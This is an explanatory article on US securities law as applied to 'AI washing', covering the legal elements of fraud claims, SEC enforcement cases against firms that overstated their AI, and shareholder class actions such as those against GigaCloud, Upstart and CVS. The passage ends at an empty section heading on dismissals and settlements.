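# Securities litigation and "AI washing" enforcement as a check on what companies say about AI

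## When a statement about AI breaks securities law

US securities law governs how companies raise money from investors and what they must disclose in return. Most of it rests on two statutes. The Securities Act of 1933 deals mainly with new offerings and requires companies to register shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, before selling them to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers the trading that follows and requires listed companies to keep reporting on their business. Both forbid companies to mislead investors on any subject, including artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2024 the SEC has brought cases against firms that lied about their AI, and shareholders have filed a growing number of lawsuits over such claims. These rules began to apply more fully to AI developers when SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026 and Anthropic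 in November 2026.

### What counts as AI washing

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI or about what its AI can do. According to *The First Real Test*, a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the SEC's AI cases, the term comes from "greenwashing", the word for inflated environmental claims. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as deliberate misrepresentation by firms that have not made matching investments in AI research or staff. That definition suits the paper's method, which detects AI washing among Chinese listed firms by checking their claims against evidence such as patents and job postings. It would not suit a court, because a company can spend billions on AI and still lie about what the AI does.

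An AI product can be slow, unreliable or even dangerous without any AI washing. If a company sells a poor shopping assistant and describes it accurately, its customers may have a complaint, but the company has not misled its investors. The main antifraud rule also often does not apply when a company knows of a flaw in its model but says nothing on the subject, because the company has made no claim that could be false.

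### Rule 10b-5 and who can use it

The SEC made Rule 10b-5 under Section 10(b) of the 1934 Act. Its text, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), has three parts. Part (b), which matters most here, forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep the speaker's other statements from being misleading. Parts (a) and (c) forbid fraudulent schemes and practices. The rule applies to "any person" and "any security", so it covers a startup pitching to venture capitalists as well as a listed company.

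The SEC enforces the rule through civil cases, in which it can seek penalties, the return of profits and a ban on serving as a company officer or director. Federal prosecutors can charge the same conduct as a crime, but they must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully. Investors, who have the most to prove, can sue for their losses, usually in a securities class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone who traded the security while the alleged deception lasted.

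An investor first needs a misstatement, meaning a particular statement that was false or misleading when the company made it. A prediction is not false just because it later fails.

The misstatement must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider the fact important. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court required a substantial likelihood that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. Overselling a chatbot is probably not material for a bank that uses it for customer service, but very probably is for a startup whose only product is the chatbot.

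The next requirement is scienter, which is intent to deceive or, in the federal appeals courts, recklessness about whether the statement is true. Carelessness is not enough. Since 1995 a private complaint has had to contain facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The investor must meet this standard without the company's internal documents, because the 1995 statute generally halts the exchange of evidence until the judge has ruled on the company's motion to dismiss. This is a serious obstacle for claims about AI, because the proof of what a model really does is in logs and test reports, and plaintiffs often depend on former employees or journalists to learn what those contain.

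Reliance is the link between a company's statement and an investor's decision to buy. Most class actions would fail if every investor had to prove it separately. Under *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, courts presume that anyone who bought actively traded shares at the market price relied on the company's public statements, because the price reflects them. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the statements had no effect on the price. Investors in an unlisted startup do not get the presumption, although they can often point to the slides that persuaded them.

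Loss causation is the link between the misstatement and the money lost. Suppose an investor pays $50 for a share that would have cost $42 had the market known the truth. If she sells at $50 before anyone finds out, she has lost nothing. If the truth comes out on the same day that the company loses a big customer for unrelated reasons, and the price drops to $35, she can recover only the part of the drop caused by the truth coming out.

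The SEC does not have to prove reliance, loss causation or that anyone lost money. Under Rule 10b-5 it must still show a material misstatement and scienter, but negligence is enough under two of the three parts of Section 17(a) of the 1933 Act, which covers offers and sales of securities. Investment advisers are also subject to a separate statute, which the SEC used in 2024 against the advisory firms Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC can therefore act against a false claim about AI that fooled no one, or before any share price has moved, where a private suit would fail.

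### Section 11 and the problem of tracing

Investors have an easier case when the error is in a registration statement, the document a company files before a public offering. Section 11 of the 1933 Act makes the company strictly liable for material misstatements and misleading omissions in it, even if they were honest mistakes. Buyers do not have to prove scienter or, ordinarily, reliance. They also do not have to prove that the error made the price fall, though the company can reduce the damages by proving that something else did.

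Section 11 favors plaintiffs in other ways, but it requires them to trace their shares. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Slack Technologies, LLC v. Pirani* (2023) that a Section 11 plaintiff must plead and prove that he bought shares registered under the faulty registration statement. Slack, a workplace messaging company, had gone public in 2019 through a direct listing, in which existing holders may sell immediately. The listing put 118 million registered and 165 million unregistered shares on the market together. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares over several months and could not say which kind he had. About 42% of the shares on offer were registered, so if his had come at random from the pool, he would almost certainly have owned some of them, but that probability does not satisfy the tracing requirement. Abhasakun and Bugni (2026), in *Tightening the Slack*, credit the decision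 with effectively ending a minority trend that let plaintiffs substitute statistical probability for tracing.

Buyers can more easily bring a Section 11 claim after a conventional initial public offering (IPO), because insiders usually agree to hold their unregistered shares for a set period, often 180 days, and until it ends every share on the market is registered. But the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Section 11 Claim on Traceability Grounds* (2026), cites a California case against the shoe company Allbirds, which had let certain employees sell unregistered shares during the first seven days of trading. The court dismissed the Section 11 claim. In another case, against the Honest Company, the judge limited the class to investors who had bought before the holding period ended. A company that lets some insiders sell on the first day may therefore avoid much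 of its strict liability, whether or not it intended to.

In *Knapp v. Barclays*, decided on March 24, 2026, the federal appeals court in New York (the Second Circuit) extended the requirement beyond unregistered shares. Barclays had replaced every four of certain exchange-traded notes with one new note, and on the same day it filed a document for the sale of further notes from its own inventory. Holders who received new notes in the exchange sued over that document. They lost because the document covered only the notes that Barclays still held, as Paul, Weiss explains. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), which represented Barclays, describes the ruling as the Second Circuit's first to address *Slack*. The reasoning suggests that investors in any company that sells securities through several offerings could have trouble suing, since they would have to show which offering theirs came from.

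Section 11 has so far played a small part in AI cases. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), a half-yearly count by a consulting firm, lists 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, all with Section 10(b) claims and only one with a Section 11 claim. Tracing probably does not fully explain this, because many disputed statements about AI appear in earnings calls and press releases, which Section 11 does not cover.

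### Puffery, opinions and forecasts

Companies have three main defences that depend on the kind of statement they made. One is puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, such as "world-class technology". Courts treat puffery as immaterial. A rough test is whether anyone could prove the statement wrong.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The speaker can still be liable if he did not hold the opinion, if it contains a false fact, or if he left out facts about its basis that contradict what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful. An investor would assume that the company had made some meaningful inquiry, and could fairly complain if its lawyers had advised the opposite. *Omnicare*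 was a Section 11 case, but appeals courts have since applied its approach to Rule 10b-5.

A statutory safe harbor in the U.S. Code protects forward-looking statements, including financial projections and management's plans for its products. A statement is protected if the company labels it as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong, or if the plaintiff cannot prove actual knowledge that it was false. Proving recklessness, which is enough elsewhere under Rule 10b-5, is not enough for these statements. The provision also does not create a duty to update a forecast that has become outdated.

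The protection has wide gaps, however. It applies only in private lawsuits, not SEC enforcement actions, and only to companies that already file regular reports. Unless the SEC provides otherwise, a company loses it for three years after a government antifraud order. It does not cover statements made in connection with an IPO, and the parallel provision for claims under the 1933 Act has the same exclusion. Amanda Rose, a law professor, told the SEC in a comment letter that the exclusion deters nearly all public projections by management in IPOs, which harms reasonable investors. A company outside the safe harbor can still rely on an older court doctrine, "bespeaks caution", under which adequate warnings can protect it from liability for a forecast. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's compliance guide, notes that this doctrine is available to both private and public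 companies.

### Silence and half-truths

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court considered how far a company may keep quiet. A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil with a sulfur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% cap for shipping fuel, to apply by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. When Macquarie announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had violated Item 303, an SEC regulation that requires companies to report known trends likely to materially affect their revenue or income, and that this violation alone amounted to fraud.

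The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b) refers to "statements made", so a plaintiff must first identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. A half-truth, which is literally true but misleading because of what it leaves out, meets this test, but a pure omission does not. The Court compared a half-truth to a child telling his parents he had dessert when he ate a whole cake, and a pure omission to the child not telling them about the cake at all.

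The ruling has limits. Section 11 still covers pure omissions, where a registration statement leaves out a fact that the rules required. The SEC can still enforce Item 303 directly. The justices declined to decide when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, or whether parts (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions.

### Five statements by one company

Imagine a company whose AI agent places online orders for shoppers, and suppose that it makes the following statements to investors.

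The statement "We are a leader in AI" is puffery, and a lawsuit based on it alone would almost certainly fail. A lawsuit could succeed if the company had no working AI at all, or if it had just presented a ranking by number of users, because "leader" would then begin to convey a fact that someone could check.

A company that says "Our model completes 95% of orders without people" has given a number about the present, so none of the three defences is of much use. The case would depend on the company's logs and on definitions: which orders count, over what period, and whether an employee who corrects an address counts as "people". If the true figure is 91%, the parties will dispute whether the difference was material to investors, and if it is near zero, they will dispute who knew. American authorities allege something close to the second situation in the case of Nate, a shopping app whose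 founder, as Quinn Emanuel recounts, claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% while contractors placed the orders by hand. He has pleaded not guilty. A true figure can also mislead, for instance if the company reached 95% only in a trial on a few hand-picked shops and did not say so.

If a company says "We expect full autonomy by 2028," its liability depends largely on where it says so. On an earnings call two years after listing, specific warnings would probably defeat a private suit. Without them, the plaintiff would need proof that an executive knew the date was false, perhaps an internal schedule pointing to 2031. The statutory safe harbor does not cover IPOs, so there the company would have to rely on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine or on *Omnicare*. The safe harbor does not apply to SEC actions in either setting. Missing the date would not by itself prove a violation.

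The fourth statement, "we believe our system is safe", is a vague opinion, so the company would also plead puffery. The case would depend on the basis for the belief. A company that had tested the agent seriously and found no grave problem would be protected even if the agent later emptied a customer's bank account. If the company's own testers had warned that strangers could hijack the agent, investors could argue that the opinion was insincere or that the company had left out the facts against it. Under Rule 10b-5, they would also need to show that the speaker knew of the warning or recklessly ignored it. If the sentence appeared in a registration statement, they would not need to show this under Section 11 for the argument about omitted facts.

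Lastly, suppose the company knows of the hijacking flaw and says nothing about it. After *Macquarie*, investors have a claim under Rule 10b-5(b) only if the flaw made something the company did say misleading. The sentence about safety would be the obvious candidate, and the 95% figure a weaker one. If no statement was misleading, the outcome depends on whether some rule required disclosure. Item 303 would require it if management knew of the flaw and the flaw was reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. The SEC could then act, as could buyers with traceable shares if the omission was in a registration statement. SEC chair Paul Atkins has proposed a safe harbor for companies that do not disclose the effects of widely publicised events likely to affect most companies, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). A flaw in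 one company's own agent would seem to fall outside it. An unlisted company that files no reports has no Item 303 duty, and if it has also said nothing about how safe or reliable its agent is, its investors have no claim under Rule 10b-5(b), however serious the flaw.

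## What the SEC has punished

The SEC brought its first two AI washing cases in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia, of Toronto, and Global Predictions, of San Francisco. Both had advertised AI that they did not use. The SEC has since acted against several companies that sell AI products and against their founders, one of whom is fighting the charges.

### Delphia and Global Predictions

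Delphia told clients that their personal data could earn them better returns. Clients would share information from their social media, bank, credit card and online shopping accounts, and the firm would use it to predict which companies were about to do well. Delphia promised on its website that it "turns your data into an unfair investing advantage", as Thomson Reuters reports. The firm wrote algorithms to manage portfolios and collected some client data between 2019 and 2023, but it never used the data in the algorithms.

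According to the law firm Davis Polk's client bulletin, *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024), Delphia admitted to SEC staff during a 2021 examination that it had not used client data to make recommendations and had no algorithm for doing so. It corrected some of its statements but kept telling investors that its algorithms made predictions from members' data.

Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC (2024) found these claims false or misleading. Much of the rest of the case had little to do with AI. According to Davis Polk, the firm said it had more than $6 billion in assets on its platform while reporting to the SEC that it managed none. It also said its models beat the International Monetary Fund's forecasts by 34%, without explaining what the figure measured, and advertised a tax-saving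 service that did not exist.

The SEC charged Delphia and Global Predictions under Sections 206(2) and 206(4) of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, as Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024) explains. Section 206(2) forbids practices that deceive clients or prospective clients, and Section 206(4) lets the SEC write rules against deceptive practices. The ABA Banking Journal lists the rules at issue as Rule 206(4)-1 on marketing and Rule 206(4)-7 on compliance policies. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

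Advisers were easier targets than listed companies. Negligence is enough under Section 206(2), so the SEC did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Under the marketing rule, advisers must also be able to back up their factual claims when the SEC asks, so much of the work of proof falls on the firm. SEC examiners also routinely inspect the records of registered advisers, as they did at Delphia. They do not inspect ordinary listed companies in this way, so the SEC usually needs a tip, a news story or an odd filing before it investigates one.

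Materiality is also simpler, because an adviser sells its method of choosing investments. When the SEC announced the two settlements, Gurbir Grewal, then its enforcement director, nevertheless warned listed companies to be careful about their own statements on AI.

### Cases against companies selling AI products

Joonko, a private startup, said it used AI to help employers find job candidates from underrepresented groups. In June 2024 the SEC sued its founder, alleging that she had invented customers and inflated the company's revenue and the number of candidates on its platform. Federal prosecutors also charged her. The SEC called the case "old school fraud using new school buzzwords". That description is fair, because the alleged lies would have been just as serious at a recruitment agency with no software.

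AI was more central to the case against Kubient, an advertising technology company that went public in 2020. Its main product, KAI, was supposed to detect when software rather than people viewed online advertisements. The company claimed in its offering documents that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. According to Quinn Emanuel, the SEC alleged in September 2024 that the company had analysed no actual data. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

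Presto Automation, then listed on Nasdaq, sold a voice assistant that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, the SEC issued an order finding that Presto had at first failed to disclose that another company supplied the speech recognition. After Presto switched to its own technology, it claimed to have eliminated the need for human order-taking, although most customers' orders still needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid no penalty. The SEC relied on provisions that do not require proof of intent and also faulted the company for lacking proper controls over what it disclosed.

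GenesisAI, a Miami startup, planned an online marketplace for AI models. It raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people under two exemptions that let small companies sell securities to the public without full registration. It projected annual revenue of up to $250 million by 2024, valued itself at more than $200 million, and claimed as many as 25 partnerships and a waiting list of customers. According to the SEC's (2026) litigation release, the marketplace was never commercially viable, the founder had estimated the valuations himself, the partnerships were unenforceable, and the waiting list did not exist.

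The SEC alleged only negligence, and in August 2026 GenesisAI and its founder settled without admitting the allegations. The founder agreed to pay about $109,000 in penalty, repayment and interest, roughly 2% of what the company had raised. Although GenesisAI was an AI company, the case was about revenue, valuation and customer demand, not the quality of any AI model.

### The case against Nate's founder

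Albert Saniger raised more than $40 million for Nate by telling investors that its app completed purchases "without human intervention". In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors in New York alleged that the true automation rate was "effectively zero", and that workers at a call center in the Philippines, and later also at a second one in Romania, had placed the orders.

They also allege that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate and had staff prioritize investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly. These details may matter more than the rate itself, because a founder who was too optimistic but believed his technology worked would have little reason to hide the figures.

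MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and is allowed to live in Spain while on a $250,000 bond. The SEC's civil case has moved more slowly because the agency first had to serve him there under an international treaty. In the criminal case, the court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for November 5. No account of that conference appears to have been published, and neither case is known to have ended.

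Quinn Emanuel calls this the first case over AI disclosures to head toward trial. Delphia, Global Predictions, Presto and GenesisAI all settled without admitting wrongdoing, and Kubient's chief executive pleaded guilty. A settlement gives the SEC's version of events, which the defendant agrees not to contest. No judge has to decide whether the statement was material, or how much human help a company can use and still call its product automated. A defendant may settle only because a trial would cost more than the penalty.

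A contested case could answer such questions, though perhaps fewer than the law firm Quinn Emanuel expects when it predicts that a verdict will either validate the SEC's approach or expose its limits. A jury gives no reasons, and the allegations against Saniger are extreme, so a conviction would give little indication of how a court would treat a company that had overstated its success rate by a few points. Other companies would learn more from a written ruling by the judge, for example on whether "without human intervention" was specific enough to be false.

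### What the cases have in common

Most of these businesses were small, and their alleged lies were easy to check. Investigators could count the orders that people had placed by hand, or ask for a customer list. The SEC needed no new law to apply this approach to AI. Quinn Emanuel traces it to older cases such as the one against Nikola, a truck maker whose video seemed to show a prototype driving when it was rolling downhill.

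None of the seven cases concerned a model's dangers, such as a company hiding a test in which its AI helped someone build a weapon, or telling investors that a system was secure when its engineers knew it wasn't. The SEC does not appear to have brought any such case over AI, although in 2022 it brought an action against Boeing over misleading statements about an aircraft's safety. One likely reason is that evidence can settle whether a product exists, while specialists can interpret the same safety test differently. A danger that has not yet caused harm may also have cost investors nothing.

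The SEC does use its power over unlisted companies. Joonko, Nate and GenesisAI were private, as was the blood-testing company Theranos, which had raised more than $700 million when the SEC charged it with fraud in 2018. An unlisted AI developer that lies to its investors risks the same charges as a listed one.

The SEC is less likely to find out when a private company lies, however. Most private companies publish no regular reports, they often make their claims in confidential presentations, and investors who discover a lie may prefer to rescue the company quietly. In June 2022, a news article questioned Nate's use of AI. The company collapsed about a year later, but the SEC did not sue its founder until April 2025, too late to warn the people who had invested.

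### Enforcement under Atkins and Woodcock

The SEC under Paul Atkins, its chairman since April 2025, says it remains interested in AI fraud. In February 2025, the agency had replaced its crypto and cyber unit with a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, whose remit includes fraud involving AI. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the agency's enforcement director is looking for both swindlers who use AI and companies that lie about it.

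David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026, told Reuters in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures and that "enforcement will be present" where companies fail to give investors accurate information (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). He did not name any companies. The article reported his remarks alongside fears of an AI bubble and of circular deals, in which AI companies finance one another's purchases, so he was probably thinking mainly of financial risks.

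Atkins and Woodcock call their policy "back to basics". Porter, Magee and Kernisky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe it as a turn from high-volume, headline-driven enforcement toward fraud, investor protection and individual accountability. The SEC's enforcement actions fell from 583 in the 2024 fiscal year to 456 in 2025 and 348 in the year that ended in September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). When it announced the latest figures, the SEC (2026) said that two-thirds of its standalone actions charged at least one individual, and Atkins said that case counts were not the most telling measure of success.

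The drop was steepest for listed companies. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reports that Cornerstone Research and New York University counted 16 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries, down from 56 a year earlier and the fewest since the count began with fiscal 2010. Only half of the 16 involved what a company had reported or disclosed to investors. That is about eight cases in a year across all subjects, including AI, in a market with thousands of listed companies.

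In a statement on its 2025 results, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) reproduces, the SEC said in its defence that fraud cases can take two years or more to show results. If that is right, the numbers may recover. The agency also criticised its previous leadership for pursuing novel legal theories. Hodgkins objects in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that for decades the agency also enforced preventive rules, which aim to stop harm before it happens.

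His objection matters for AI because the cases against Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto rested partly on rules about marketing, compliance and internal controls. If the SEC pursued only deliberate fraud, it would give up some of its easiest AI cases. It has not limited itself in this way. GenesisAI was a negligence case, and WilmerHale notes two recent sweeps against advisers accused of misleading filings.

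### Whether AI needs its own disclosure rule

The SEC has no disclosure rule specifically for AI and continues to rely on its existing rules. In June 2024 its corporate finance staff said that existing requirements could apply to material information about AI, and that they would check whether companies had a reasonable basis for their claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee asked for more disclosure. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that the committee wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, to disclose how their boards oversee it and, where material, to report its effects on their operations and on consumers.

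There is a good case for not having a special rule on AI. The SEC brought all seven cases without one, because a lie about AI is unlawful for the same reason as a lie about oil reserves. A rule written around today's technology could soon be out of date. It could also lead companies with little AI to write pages of standard wording about how they oversee it.

But the antifraud rules apply mainly to what companies choose to say, and existing disclosure duties leave the initial judgment of what is material to each company. The committee found that disclosure was uneven, which makes companies hard to compare. General rules also work better when companies expect the SEC to enforce them, and the SEC now brings very few cases against listed companies.

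The committee's request that companies define AI seems the most useful part of its proposal, and it would cost them little. Once a company has defined AI in writing, others can check its claims against that definition, and the company would find it harder to argue later that the word was too vague to mislead anyone. The proposal would do less to get a model's dangers disclosed, since a company could still decide that they were not material. It would probably have made no difference at Nate, which did not file public reports.

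## What shareholder suits over AI have achieved

Shareholders sue listed companies over AI far more often than the SEC does. Cornerstone Research, which compiles its figures with Stanford Law School, counted 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. Judges have let several of these suits go ahead, often where a company had made a specific claim about its AI and former employees contradicted it. Investors have recovered little money so far, and no AI case appears to have reached a jury verdict.

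### What the counts include

Cornerstone Research's category of AI suits is much wider than AI washing. It includes a suit if the company develops AI models, makes products for AI infrastructure or uses AI in its business, and the allegations concern AI or the risks of using it. Of the 15 suits in the first half of 2026, seven concerned the development of AI and five concerned data centers. A suit accusing a company of overstating demand for its data centers could therefore count, even if the company never said anything about what AI can do.

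Other firms define AI suits differently. NERA's *Federal Filings Rise in the First Half of 2026* (2026), from an economics consultancy, counts 18 for the same six months. CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), from another consultancy, counts 9 for 2023, 23 for 2024 and 21 for 2025. CRA searched complaints for terms such as "machine learning" and then read them. It suggests that the SEC's first AI washing cases may have prompted the jump in 2024, though companies had also begun to talk about AI much more by then.

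Section 11 claims are more common in CRA's sample than in Cornerstone Research's latest figures. They appear in 22 of the 87 suits CRA found from 2021 to March 2026. But 13 of those 22 date from 2021 and 2022, around the end of a boom in stock market listings. If many AI companies now go public, these claims will probably become more common again.

### From market losses to settlements

In the first half of 2026, AI suits made up 13% of core filings, which exclude suits over mergers, but accounted for $385 billion, or 73%, of "disclosure dollar loss". This measure is the change in a company's market value from the trading day before the alleged deception ended to the trading day after it ended.

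Cornerstone Research calculates its market-loss figure for new suits, including those that judges will later dismiss, so the figure does not indicate liability. It does not measure damages either, because it reflects all the news that reached the market at the time and covers every share, including those bought years before the alleged lie. A few giant companies can dominate the total. On a related measure, which starts from the highest market value during the period each suit covers, two AI suits made up 66% of the losses in all class actions. Microsoft is probably one of the two companies.

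Suppose a company has 100 million shares and its share price falls by $50 when bad news comes out, cutting its market value by $5 billion. Investors can trace only $20 of the fall to the company's lie, because the rest came from a weak forecast on the same day. They bought 10 million shares at the inflated price and still held them when the truth emerged. Their damages are 10 million times $20, or $200 million, which is 4% of the loss in market value.

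Companies usually settle for much less than the estimated damages. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements* (2026) gives a median settlement of $20 million and an average of $56.4 million for the first half of 2026. In Rule 10b-5 cases, the median settlement was 5.4% of estimated damages. At that rate, the company in the example would pay about $10.8 million, roughly 0.2% of the $5 billion. It might pay more, because Cornerstone Research estimates damages much as plaintiffs' lawyers do, from the price drops on the days when the truth allegedly came out. A lawyer who blamed the lie for the whole $50 would estimate damages of $500 million, 5.4% of which is $27 million.

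Investors may also struggle to prove how much a false claim cost them. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed an order that had let investors sue Boeing as a class. Their expert had listed possible ways to calculate damages without saying which he would use or how. This could be a serious problem in AI cases, because the market's general enthusiasm for AI may fade in the same week that a false claim is exposed, and an expert has to separate the two effects.

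### What investors say companies hid

CRA counts 37 suits with AI washing claims. Some suits allege that a capability did not exist, much as the SEC alleged at Nate. Investors in Opendoor, which buys and resells homes, say the company claimed its pricing algorithm needed no human intervention, when people were setting the prices because the algorithm was "largely inaccurate". Investors in iLearningEngines say it misled them about its AI credentials, and federal prosecutors have also charged its chief executive and finance chief with fraud.

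Suits over weak performance or demand are more common than AI washing suits, with 67 in CRA's count. Investors in the chipmaker Skyworks, for example, say it overstated its ability to profit from people buying new phones for their AI features. Of the 37 AI washing suits, 27 also make claims of this kind. In *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, Shah, Riper and Nasta (2026) instead find that AI washing is the largest category, with 33 of 51 suits. They have no separate category for demand, and they count a false claim that AI drove a company's growth as AI washing.

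Only six suits in CRA's sample concern the cost of AI. In one, investors accuse Oracle of understating what it would spend on AI infrastructure. A larger case, which a Michigan pension fund filed against Microsoft in June 2026, concerns both cost and weak demand. *Microsoft AI Class Action Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) reports that the fund accuses Microsoft of promoting its Copilot assistants while knowing that they had serious usability problems and were losing market share. The fund also alleges that Microsoft needed to spend billions more on AI and divert computing capacity from Azure, its profitable cloud business. In another suit, shareholders accuse Microsoft's leaders of praising its AI products and its partnership with OpenAI while the company broke copyright law to train its models and fell behind competitors (Law360, *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*). No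 court is known to have ruled on the merits of these allegations.

CRA found only one suit accusing a company of hiding its reliance on AI, the case against the healthcare company CVS. Companies have a motive to exaggerate their use of AI when investors like it and to hide it when customers or regulators would object. The motive to hide it may become more common as companies use AI for decisions about people.

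### Why some claims survive

GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods, told investors that it used "complex AI software". A New York judge ruled in January 2025 that investors had adequately alleged that this was false. According to Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025), the judge relied largely on accounts from IT and supply chain employees, who said the company used manual computations that took 100 IT staff to maintain. Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation* explains that investors in Sema4, a health testing company, also got past a motion to dismiss with the help of former employees, who said its "health intelligence platform" had never existed.

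Such witnesses can make up for the internal documents that investors lack at this stage, but only if they give details. When investors sued Tesla over its statements about driving without human intervention, one witness said that staff "absolutely" knew the statements were exaggerated. The judge found this too vague and dismissed the investors' claims.

Investors in Vicor, which makes power components for computing hardware, claimed the company had misled them about an expected agreement with a major customer. The judge dismissed the claims in June 2025 because Vicor had expressed expectations about the future and had not promised a deal, and because the investors had not adequately alleged scienter. These reasons had little to do with AI, and an AI company that predicts large orders has the same protection as any other company.

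Upstart, an online lending platform that uses AI to assess borrowers, has faced two rounds of litigation. In the older case, in Ohio, investors say its model could not handle rapidly rising interest rates and needed manual intervention. In September 2023 the judge let claims about the model proceed but found that some other statements could not support a claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors' AI Suit* (2023). The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse records that the investors requested class certification in February 2024 and that the judge ruled on it in March 2025.

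The newer case began in California in April 2026 and concerns a later version, Model 22. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) reports the investor's claim that this model overreacted to bad economic signals and approved too few loans, which cost the company revenue. The older case alleged that Upstart's model adapted too little to the economy. The two claims are compatible because each depends on what Upstart had told investors about the model at the time. The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) places the newer case among suits against "AI-and" businesses, which apply AI to a traditional trade such as lending and then disappoint investors.

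The property website Zillow also failed to get a suit over its technology dismissed. It had used algorithms to help price homes that it bought and resold, a business it closed after heavy losses. *Consequences Clear for Firms that are AI-Washing* (Saldamando and Villegas, 2026) lists Zillow with GigaCloud, Upstart and Sema4 as cases in which specific, verifiable statements about AI could support a fraud claim. Saldamando and Villegas work for a law firm that represents investors, so they have reason to stress the victories. But their explanation fits the rule on puffery, because a witness can contradict a claim of "complex AI software".

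### CVS and the undisclosed use of AI

The CVS case goes further because it does not depend on a boast about AI. CVS owns Aetna, which insures older Americans through Medicare Advantage. The government pays private insurers in this program a fixed sum for each member, so they keep more when they pay for less care. Investors allege that CVS used AI to refuse medically necessary care after hospital stays, and hid this by attributing its profits to other causes, such as people seeking less care during the pandemic.

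In August 2026, Judge Margaret Garnett dismissed some of the investors' claims against CVS and let others proceed (*Opinion & Order*, 2026). The surviving claims rest on "actionable half-truths" about the effects of AI, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. In a passage quoted by BFA (2026), a law firm on the investors' side, the judge wrote that AI and prior authorizations, the approvals CVS required before paying for some care, had saved the company a "whopping" $1.1 billion, yet it had named "specific factors as the primary drivers" of its success.

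This fits the rule in *Macquarie*. CVS might have been safe under Rule 10b-5(b) if it had reported its profits without explaining them, but once it named the main causes, leaving out a large one could mislead. The ruling could encourage companies to explain less, although Item 303 still requires them to discuss their results to some extent.

The $1.1 billion is weaker evidence about AI than it first seems. It is CVS's internal estimate, cited in a Senate investigation, of what the company saved by denying authorization requests. According to the facts in Garnett's order, the AI tools could not deny a request on their own. They approved some automatically and recommended which services should need authorization, and most of their savings were administrative. CVS expected a separate AI project aimed at medical costs to save $77.3 million over three years, which a jury might find immaterial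 for a company of its size.

The investors can now look for better evidence. BLB&G, another of their law firms, reports on its case page, *Louisiana Sheriffs Pension and Relief Fund v. CVS Health Corporation, et al*, that the judge refused to reconsider her decision in October 2026. The exchange of evidence is due to end in June 2027.

Investors also often argue that a company warned of a possible problem that had already occurred. CRA counts 24 suits over AI risk disclosures, and the Michigan fund makes this argument against Microsoft. Cornerstone Research explains that the Second Circuit narrowed the argument in May 2026, in a case against the clothing retailer Gap. Gap had warned that it might misjudge demand, and investors said it already had. The court held that such a warning is not misleading just because the risk has materialised in some way, particularly when every company in the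 industry faces that risk. A general warning that AI products may disappoint would probably get the same protection, but a warning about a specific failure that had already happened might not. The decision does not bind the court in Washington state hearing the Michigan fund's case.

### Dismissals and settlements so far

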